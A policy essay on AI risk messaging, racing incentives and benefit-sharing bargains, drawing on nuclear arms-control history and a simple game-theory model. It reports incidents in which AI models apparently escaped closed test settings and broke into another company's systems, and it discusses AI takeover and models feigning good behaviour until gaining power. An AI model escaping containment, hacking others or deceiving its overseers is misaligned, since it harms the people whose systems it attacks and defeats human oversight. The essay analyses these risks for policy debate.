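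Several proposals tie benefits to restraint more tightly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint international project and a global moratorium. Member states would receive economic benefits even without access to the consortium's internal research. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a plan that would also penalize outsiders by requiring states with certified safety rules to restrict their trade in AI products with states that lack them.

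Most of these bargains would secure restraint from countries that aren't racing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* says that sharing could attract states that are not at the forefront of AI development. Their support could help a moratorium hold, but slowing the present race would require the United States to offer something to China. China most obviously lacks advanced chips, which would help it catch up. Clare and colleagues acknowledge that sharing resources could spread dangerous capabilities, and that competition with China will make governments selective about whom they help. Medicines and cheap access to models would be safer to share, but countries may get them through the market anyway. People in more than 150 countries have already downloaded open-source models.

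A promise to share later is also hard to believe. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. The two difficulties they identify apply equally to a promise to share wealth. A penalty that seems enormous now might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. And the people who made the promise may be replaced, or changed by power, before they have to keep it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it.

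So a speaker who makes the prize sound bigger also makes the promise to share it less believable. Patell and Guest still see some hope for a deal, because a rival needs much less reassurance if it doubts that dominance is possible or expects to catch up later. By their reasoning, the double message is more likely to produce a deal if the speaker leaves out the rivalry claim.

### Anthropic's race to the top

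Anthropic has tried to get some of the benefits of a bargain without any agreement, through a strategy it calls a "race to the top". A company adopts a safety practice, customers and officials come to expect it, and competitors copy it to avoid looking worse. Both halves of the message help, because the danger makes people care about safety and the prize makes them want to buy AI from a company that offers safety.

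In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave the example of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which commits the company to stricter safeguards as its models become more dangerous. He said that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months of its publication. That is a little generous, since OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, but Google DeepMind took eight months and Meta more than a year. The British government had also asked companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on them.

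Another story Amodei told in the same conversation shows the limits of the strategy. Before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly because it didn't want to set off a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and set one off. Competitors will copy a policy document that requires little of them until their models become dangerous. They have no such reason to copy a delay, because a rival's delay gives them the market. The race to the top can therefore produce common tests and shared thresholds more easily than it can slow development.

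### The entente

Amodei proposed something more forceful for states in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024). The essay is mostly about the prize, including the possibility that AI could cure most diseases, but it also recommends an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei called the stick, and would offer what he called the carrot, a share of AI's benefits, to countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. He compared this offer to the Atoms for Peace program of the 1950s.

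The plan offers a bargain even to the coalition's worst adversaries. As more countries joined, these adversaries would become isolated until they were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". They would stop competing with the democracies and in return receive the benefits and avoid fighting a superior enemy. Amodei thinks it matters a great deal who sets the terms, because he fears that AI could make dictatorships permanent.

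The physicist Max Tegmark quoted this passage in *The Hopium Wars* and called the strategy a suicide race. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark argued that everyone would lose an AGI race because companies are much closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He added that some supporters of the strategy privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

Tegmark's objection assumes that control is very hard, and Amodei is more hopeful about that. But even if Amodei is right, the plan has a problem because its offer to rivals includes, in Schelling's terms, a threat. Rivals would have to wait until the coalition was strong enough to defeat them and then accept its conditions, which is hard to distinguish from surrender.

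The offer of AI's benefits may also seem threatening. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* reads the plan as using those benefits to persuade autocracies to stop competing, then using AI to defeat their censorship and help democratize them. China's leaders could hardly see that as a gain to share. A critic in Current Affairs, writing about an Amodei essay on AI's risks, attacked his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and objected that he was helping to arm an American government that had just invaded another country. Governments that aren't dictatorships might also wonder what such a coalition would do with its superiority.

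By June 2026 Amodei had changed the offer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he still wants a coalition that begins with like-minded democracies, shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries, but safety is now a much larger part of the plan. Members would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks. At home, he wants mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and wants the government to have the power to block dangerous ones. He says countries would keep authority over their own affairs, that the coalition could admit members that are "less naturally aligned" if they met its standards, and that ideally the whole world would join.

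This is closer to an exchange of benefits for restraint. China could in principle join without first losing a contest, but it would have to give up AI-powered repression, which its leaders may consider essential to staying in power. Amodei also makes the rivalry claim about as strongly as anyone, writing that a country three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The coalition is supposed to "contain and outcompete" regimes that refuse to join. His later call for industry-wide pacing is a separate proposal, aimed first at rival companies.

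### The atomic bargain, 1946–1970

Amodei's reference to Atoms for Peace points to the best historical test of these ideas, which is nuclear technology. In the 1940s the United States saw in it the potential for both catastrophe and abundance, and tried several ways of sharing the abundance in return for restraint.

The first was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee, and David Lilienthal led its expert advisers, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The report concluded that a ban on bombs backed only by inspectors would fail. The routes to atomic power and atomic bombs were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", so inspectors would constantly have to guess how a country intended to use its plants.

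The advisers proposed giving an international Atomic Development Authority control of the world's uranium and of every dangerous plant. If only the Authority could enrich uranium, a country that built its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave. The Authority would also license safer activities to individual countries and do research, because the advisers thought an agency that only policed others would struggle to attract good scientists. They also wanted to spread the Authority's plants around the world, so that a country that seized the ones on its territory would alarm everyone else without gaining a large lead.

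In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. His speech was an almost pure example of dual framing. He told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", and that behind the "black portent" of the atomic age lay a hope. But he also said that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, and that the United States would keep its bombs until the new controls were working.

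Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, banning the weapons and destroying existing ones before setting up controls. The United States went ahead with atomic tests at Bikini Atoll that July. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out because the Soviet Union did not consent. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

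Stalin had already ordered a crash program to build a bomb, so perhaps no offer would have worked. Still, the failure counts against the idea that rivals will agree once someone explains the shared danger and prize. Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. The entente would ask China to accept a similar order, in which the democracies gain their lead first and share later.

President Eisenhower tried a more modest exchange in December 1953. In his Atoms for Peace speech, he told the UN that America's atomic stockpile already had many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. He proposed that governments contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity generation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, and the United States and other suppliers helped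 dozens of countries train scientists and build research reactors.

Some of that help went into bombs. Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in the nuclear device it exploded in 1974, and called the explosion peaceful.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, turned the exchange into law. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they received recognition of their right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help with it. The five countries that had tested weapons before 1967 promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The treaty also offered the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which supporters imagined using to dig canals,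 but no country ever received them.

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but today nine do. The treaty probably helped, though it's hard to say how much of that was due to the promise of peaceful technology. Many members had never wanted a bomb. Others, such as West Germany and Japan, gave up the option while under American protection, and every country had a reason to want its neighbors bound by the same rule.

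### Did sharing nuclear technology backfire?

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely both to start a weapons program and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. Even help that looked innocent, such as training scientists or supplying power reactors, raised the risk.

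Some of this may reflect which countries asked for help, since a government that secretly wants a bomb has an extra reason to want a reactor. Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civilian programs also restrain governments, because they attract attention, which makes a secret weapons program easier to detect, and leave a country dependent on foreign suppliers who can punish it.

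Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because sharing can give a country both the ability to build a weapon and a reason not to. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the supplier provides. India kept its reactor after breaking its promise, whereas a country that relies on regular deliveries of foreign fuel can lose them if it breaks its promise. For AI, this is a reason to prefer giving countries access to models on the supplier's own computers over giving them chips or the models themselves. The recipient would lose access if it cheated. It would also depend on the supplier, which Clare and colleagues list as a drawback of benefit sharing.

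### Can anyone separate AI's benefits from its dangers?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explores proposals for an "IAEA for AI" and an "NPT for AI". Both proposals assume that something like the nuclear bargain could work again. That bargain depended on a partial separation between nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Most power reactors use uranium that is less than 5% uranium-235, while bombs typically use uranium that is about 90%. Inspectors can measure this percentage, weigh the material and check whether any is missing.

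Even this separation was imperfect, because enriching uranium for a reactor takes most of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from security agreements, examines whether any members have been suspected of breaking them. Some NPT members clearly have been. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and North Korea joined the treaty, left it and tested a bomb in 2006.

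Computing power is the closest thing AI has to uranium, because training the most powerful models takes large numbers of specialized chips, which few companies can make, in data centers that are hard to hide. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a possible regime of restraint that would limit training compute, consolidate hardware, restrict research and verify compliance internationally. It suggests that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their major data centers are and what their models can do. The details could come later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a draft treaty, notes that the NPT also left the specifics of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could itself help by monitoring arms control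 agreements and allowing countries to make binding commitments.

But inspectors can learn less from a chip count every year. The amount of material a bomb needs changes little, while Amodei estimated at the Council on Foreign Relations that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that took 64,000 chips to train would take 1,000 three years later. A treaty would have to either keep lowering its limits, which would restrict more and more ordinary uses, or restrict the research that makes training cheaper. People can also copy a finished model, which they can't do with plutonium.

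No one can tell from the chips what a model is for, either. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Amodei acknowledged that this is difficult when a student taking a virology course and a terrorist might ask the same question. And a government that trains its own model can leave those refusals out.

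Tegmark thinks a cleaner separation is possible. He would let companies build "tool AI", which people can control and which helps with specific goals, but keep AGI off the market until its makers could prove it safe. He argues that tool AI can deliver almost everything people want, including better medicine and safer roads. If he's right, the United States and China could both have most of the prize without the worst of the danger. But he wrote this in 2024, and the systems that have since spread through the economy are largely general. Amodei reports that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. If the benefits depend heavily on general ability, a country would give up many of them by settling for tool AI.

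A country can receive a cure without receiving the dangerous model that discovered it, much as a hospital can use medical isotopes without owning a reactor, so cures are a sensible thing to offer in return for restraint. Economic and military power are much harder to share this way. Japan gave up nuclear weapons and still became rich. But if Amodei is right that AI will become the main source of both wealth and military strength, a country that gave up the most advanced AI would give up far more than Japan did, and a supply of medicines might not seem like much in return.

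## The case for stressing only danger, only benefit, or neither

A bargain over AI needs a prize that somebody can keep, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of Yudkowsky's nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think there isn't one. According to AI Frontiers' summary of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, badly enough to threaten humanity's survival. If they're right, offering anyone a share of superintelligence's benefits is misleading, because there won't be any.

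Other critics of the double message would keep the prize and drop the danger, and some would drop both.

### Danger without a prize

In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that good people should race to build superintelligence so that bad people don't win. They write that current techniques don't produce AI that does what its operators intend. Fixing this would normally take a lot of trial and error, but with superintelligence a single error could leave no chance to try again. They note that the operators at Chernobyl had a well-understood reactor and safety manuals, which they neglected, whereas AI engineers have no such manuals. They argue that the builder's good intentions therefore don't help, because an AI doesn't simply take on the preferences of the people closest to it.

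This belief would change a race more than belief in a somewhat larger danger would. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's scores, a country that raced alone got at least 3. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, that country and every other would get 0. A leader who believed this would have no reason to race, whatever the rival did, and would want a treaty only to stop others. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think the main obstacle to stopping is that world leaders don't realize the danger.

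Mentioning a prize could weaken the warning. A president who hears that superintelligence might cure cancer or kill everyone may conclude that a careful builder would get the cure. Tone may also matter. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious, focus-group-tested language and might rise up against AI if someone made the case plainly.

But this message works only on people who accept all of it. A review in Lawfare objects that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Someone who thinks alignment is hard but possible will believe that careful developers can win the prize, which is roughly what OpenAI's founders believed.

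Campaigners who want a broad coalition also tend to mention AI's benefits. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this will be done "safely and controllably". The statement mentions no benefits, but the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), promises controllable AI tools for health, energy and education. One signatory, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, wanted people to develop such tools "rapidly".

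So the campaign also uses dual framing, but it attributes the danger and the prize to different kinds of AI. This probably helped it recruit both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, along with the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was reporting 134,015 signatures.

The institute also released a poll of Americans in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark summed this up as 95% of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because plenty of people would like their government both to regulate AI and to beat China.

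### Is a balanced tone misleading?

Zvi Mowshowitz has a narrower complaint, about how Dario Amodei balances danger and benefit. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of about 20,000 words on AI's dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei asked people who discuss the risks to avoid "doomerism", admit uncertainty and intervene "as surgically as possible". He thought that language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, along with calls for extreme action, had caused a political backlash against safety.

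In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz called Amodei's position "asymmetric bothsidesism". By standing halfway between people who expect doom and people who deny any risk, Amodei implies that both are about equally wrong, but Mowshowitz thinks the worried are much closer to the truth. He also objected to Amodei's phrase "autonomy risks" because it sounds far more civilized than "AI takeover". He blamed the backlash mostly on a coordinated effort by economic interests, and argued that at some point restraint keeps anyone from hearing the message.

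Mowshowitz quoted another critic, Harlan Stewart, who pointed out that Anthropic had reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 the company said it should always act as if alignment might be extremely hard unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In the essay, Amodei wrote that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". A reader could easily miss this change because both statements sound prudent.

 

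Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, an estimate that is hard to reconcile with the essay's measured tone. It also points out that almost nobody would accept even a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. But Mowshowitz's complaint is about proportion, and it doesn't require silence about the prize. He writes that if people stay in control of AI, there will be enough wealth to give everyone material abundance. He also concedes part of Amodei's history of the backlash, calling the 2023 letter asking for a pause a mistake and saying several proposed laws would have covered models that were too small.

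### Benefit without the doom

Fear also does harm if it delays something good. In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was "a form of murder". In another essay that year, he wrote that the greatest risk of all was China winning global dominance in AI.

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. So the argument about lives works if the danger is tiny, or if delay does nothing to reduce it. Andreessen thinks the danger is tiny, but someone who puts the chance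 of extinction at 10% can accept everything he says about the value of AI and still want to wait.

David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI czar, puts more weight on rivals. He said a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling data and identifying AI-generated content. He added that America won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material fairly strictly. But China's rules don't delay the release of powerful models in the way Sacks fears, so Kahn has shown only that China is willing to regulate AI.

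Mark Zuckerberg has promoted the benefit-first position in both advertising and writing. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Meta began running commercials that invited viewers to "call us dreamers". On August 10 he published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, where he expressed surprise that AI developers' own talk was "so filled with doom". He wants everyone to have a personal superintelligence, and thinks that safety will come from a balance of power among them. He argues that a superintelligent lawyer would let its owner win cases unfairly if nobody else had one, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone did.

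The lawyers balance because each side can answer the other in court. A pandemic is different because a virus may spread faster than a vaccine can be distributed. Zuckerberg admits that there are few precedents for judging biological risk and proposes to change strategy if harmful examples emerge. Mowshowitz had written months earlier that the first successful biological attack could be catastrophic, which is the reason to worry about waiting for harmful examples.

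News coverage criticized the timing of Zuckerberg's essay. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the essay came out days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) remarked that he was comparing AI to earlier inventions while AI systems were breaking out of the closed environments where developers test them.

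But the essay is less one-sided than the advertising. Zuckerberg discusses job losses, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, tyranny and loss of control over AI. He describes how an AI that improves itself on a fraction of the world's computing power could outweigh everyone else's AI combined and become "the singular superintelligence we fear". He also proposes modest safety coordination, in which laboratories would give the government early versions of their models and independent boards would approve releases.

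Zuckerberg also says he doesn't understand why people who expect AI to make most of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it, but he gives a reason to rush himself. He writes that any laboratory that doesn't put substantial computing power into self-improving AI "will inherently fall behind", so Meta must build enough to stay competitive. He warns that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead. This is the rivalry claim, and a Chinese official would learn more about American intentions from it than from remarks about doom. Talking mainly about benefits doesn't make a race less likely if the speaker also says that a month's delay could endanger his country's lead.

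### AI as a normal technology

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI that Yudkowsky and Zuckerberg share. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly and under human control. On this view, there is no single moment when somebody wins superintelligence or loses control of it, so there is much less to race for.

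Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI models from adopting them. They write that the "shrill" American talk of an arms race with China has been about invention, and has not led to a comparable rush to adopt AI carelessly. It is also not clear that this talk has slowed regulation, since American state legislatures introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 alone. They argue that a country that adopts unsafe AI mostly hurts itself, and compare this with nuclear power, which never had an equivalent of the nuclear weapons race because an accident at a power plant does most of its damage nearby.

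That comparison covers accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI and cyberattacks on foreign countries, where a government might hope to gain at a rival's expense. Their argument is therefore a good reason for countries not to race to put AI into hospitals and banks, but a weaker reason not to race to put it into armies.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the real risk may be zero and that research may show this. They think it is more like the risk of an asteroid strike than the risk of nuclear war. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always either zero or 100%, and better measurements resolved which it was. The chance of nuclear war depends on choices that nobody has made yet.

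To explain why it might be, they imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it control of anything important. They admit that an AI might instead pretend to behave well until it had power, but regard this as an engineering problem that developers already test for.

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy argument challenges dual framing more directly, because it implies that acting on the danger claim does harm even as a precaution. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and worsen ordinary dangers such as surveillance and inequality. Spreading AI widely would do the reverse. A government therefore can't avoid the problem by choosing a policy halfway between the two. They prefer resilience, meaning defenses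 that help whatever happens, such as more secure software and better screening of orders for dangerous biological material. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 follow-up, they again argued for resilience and against restricting what companies may release.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI without aligning it. An incident in July 2026 tested the last claim. Kahn reported that OpenAI's models escaped from the closed setting in which researchers were running them and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The paperclip argument relies on systems misbehaving in low-stakes settings first. These models did misbehave in a supposedly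 low-stakes setting, but they still harmed another company. On the other hand, Zuckerberg wrote that Hugging Face used widely available open models to patch its vulnerabilities, which is the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

### The distraction argument

The 2023 *Nature* editorial gives a different reason to stop talking about an all-powerful machine. It says such talk, besides fueling competition between nations, lets executives and technologists dominate the discussion, excluding other communities. In the passage that the AI Now Institute republished, its director, Amba Kak, says that industry leaders' open letters are "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The editorial calls for discussion of "actual risks" instead.

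*Big bang, low bar* replies directly to the editorial. As the title suggests, a large enough harm deserves attention even if it is unlikely. Contrasting extinction with "actual risks" assumes that extinction isn't one, which is the point in dispute.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the distraction argument more carefully. Supporters of the argument need to show that talk of extinction causes effects such as hype, investment and the prominence of technology executives, and that these effects divert attention from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. This is a good explanation of events after 2022, though it can't explain the early funding of DeepMind and OpenAI, which came years before ChatGPT.

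Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

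Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

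The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised AI's perceived capability to cause such harm by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Compared with the control group, those ratings changed as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
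|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they were testing 69 hypotheses and would find some effects by chance. Only the increase in the first row is clearly significant.

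The one decrease wasn't small, and it only just missed the threshold. After reading about extinction, people in the second experiment thought immediate harms would matter less. But the larger third experiment found a slight change in the other direction, and its participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

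The experiments are weaker evidence about institutions. People can report being very worried about every risk on a questionnaire, but a legislature that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes herself claimed only that attention to long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments also didn't test dual framing, because no group read about danger and benefits together.

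### Why people doubt a company's warning

The headlines in those experiments looked like newspaper reports, but a warning from an AI company faces more suspicion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observed that when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI, critics hear either hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing".

The journalist Karl Bode, one of those critics, wrote in *Selling You The End Of The World* that news coverage of Anthropic's warnings about losing control was free marketing for a company that wants people to think its software is far more capable than it is. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, reproduced on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger called a similar theory "demonstrably false" because the fear of extinction is decades older than Anthropic or OpenAI. He allowed that chief executives might sometimes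 exaggerate to hype their products.

Krueger's history shows that the companies didn't invent the fear, but they could still be exploiting it as marketing. Better evidence against the marketing theory comes from people without a commercial stake. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios. Meta knows a good deal about advertising and chose to promote optimism, which also counts slightly against the theory. Fear might still help Anthropic, since it sells to businesses that want a careful supplier.

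Other critics think the warnings are aimed at legislators and serve regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes regulation to protect itself from competitors. Eric Miller, a technology adviser, made this charge in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argued that only rich companies could afford the independent testing Amodei wants, that a ten-person startup couldn't cope with complex safety rules, and that restrictions on open-source models would push customers toward companies like Anthropic. He compared this to drug companies designing the approval process for generic drugs so that no generic ever reaches the market.

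The argument became a public quarrel in August 2026. According to Kahn, the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, one of the podcast's hosts, repeated his accusation of regulatory capture, and Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and adding to opposition to data centers.

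Amodei answered on August 15 that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He said many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training. He also said that the cost of computing, not regulation, concentrated power in AI.

The exemptions answer Miller's point about the ten-person startup. They don't help a company that grows big enough to threaten Anthropic, which is the competitor Anthropic would most like to stop. But Anthropic's record doesn't much suggest a plot to bring in strict rules. Mowshowitz complains that it used its preference for surgical intervention to oppose modest bills, including California's SB 1047. Amodei's proposals could still entrench Anthropic even if he is sincere, so the details of a law matter more than his motives.

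Amodei said the underlying problem with public opinion was a decades-long "crisis of trust" in companies and governments. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reported Amodei's view that people would dismiss as deceptive an advertisement saying AI will cure cancer, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". He thought that, until then, honesty about risk would be no worse for trust than ignoring it, and perhaps better.

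Axios gives him some support, reporting that Americans had soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers well before most of them heard that it might cause extinction. But Amodei had added to the worry about jobs with his well-known prediction that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Ma noted that Amodei and Altman had both recently toned down such predictions while their companies were preparing to sell shares. Either man may have changed his mind, but a listener who already suspected marketing would take the timing as confirmation.

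People may find a warning more believable when the speaker has to give something up to make it. In September 2026, according to Axios, a researcher resigning from Anthropic gave a warning much like those Amodei had been giving for years, and it prompted many members of Congress to call for new regulation. This example is only suggestive, because Axios attributed the response to the warning's tone and timing, and the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed Washington.

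Safety coordination depends most on whether officials and rivals believe the warning. Sacks had helped run American AI policy and still took Anthropic's warnings for a business strategy. An official who thinks that way will see a proposal for common tests as an attempt to burden competitors, even if the tests are good.

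## How danger and prize change the incentive to race

Suppose every developer believed both that AI could cause a catastrophe and that it would bring an enormous prize. Some might still race while others held back, depending on how they weighed the danger against the prize. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can show when a developer would do better to hold back than to race.

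### An example with two developers

In a simple model, two developers can each go slow or fast. The winner gets a prize worth V and the loser gets sV, where the fraction s measures how shareable the prize is. If they go at the same pace, each wins half the time. If only one goes fast, it wins with probability q. The chance of a catastrophe is p₀ if both go slow and p₁ if one goes fast. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each developer also loses L.

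Now suppose they have agreed to go slow. Neither has a reason to cheat as long as

(1 − p₀)(1 + s)V/2 − p₀L ≥ (1 − p₁)[q + (1 − q)s]V − p₁L

The left side is what each developer can expect if both keep the agreement. The right side is what a cheat can expect.

Suppose the prize V is 100 and a side that cheats by going fast has an 80% chance (q) of winning. The chance of catastrophe is zero if both sides go slow and 10% if one goes fast. If the winner takes everything, keeping the agreement is worth 50, and cheating is worth 72 (80% × 90% × 100) minus a tenth of L, the loss from a catastrophe. The agreement therefore holds only if L is at least 220. If the loser gets half as much as the winner, keeping the agreement is worth 75 and cheating is worth 81 minus a tenth of L, so the agreement holds if L is at least 60.

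| What the loser gets | Prize (V) | Loss needed for restraint (L) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 220 |
| Nothing | 200 | 440 |
| Half of the winner's prize | 100 | 60 |
| Half of the winner's prize | 200 | 120 |
| 70% of the winner's prize | Any | 0 |

Doubling the prize doubles the loss needed to deter cheating, so doubling both the prize and the loss does not change whether developers are deterred. Making AI sound twice as catastrophic and twice as valuable therefore gives them no new reason to race or to hold back. Repeating the message more forcefully changes their incentives only if it changes what they believe about the ratio of danger to prize or about the loser's share.

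Raising the loser's share of the prize from nothing to half cuts the catastrophe loss needed to deter cheating by almost three quarters. Talking down a prize that the winner keeps would have the same effect only if it convinced developers that the prize was worth 27 instead of 100. At a share of about 70%, neither developer would cheat even if they lost nothing in a catastrophe beyond the prize itself. The rivalry claim largely assumes that the loser's share is close to zero.

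### Danger from AI and danger from haste

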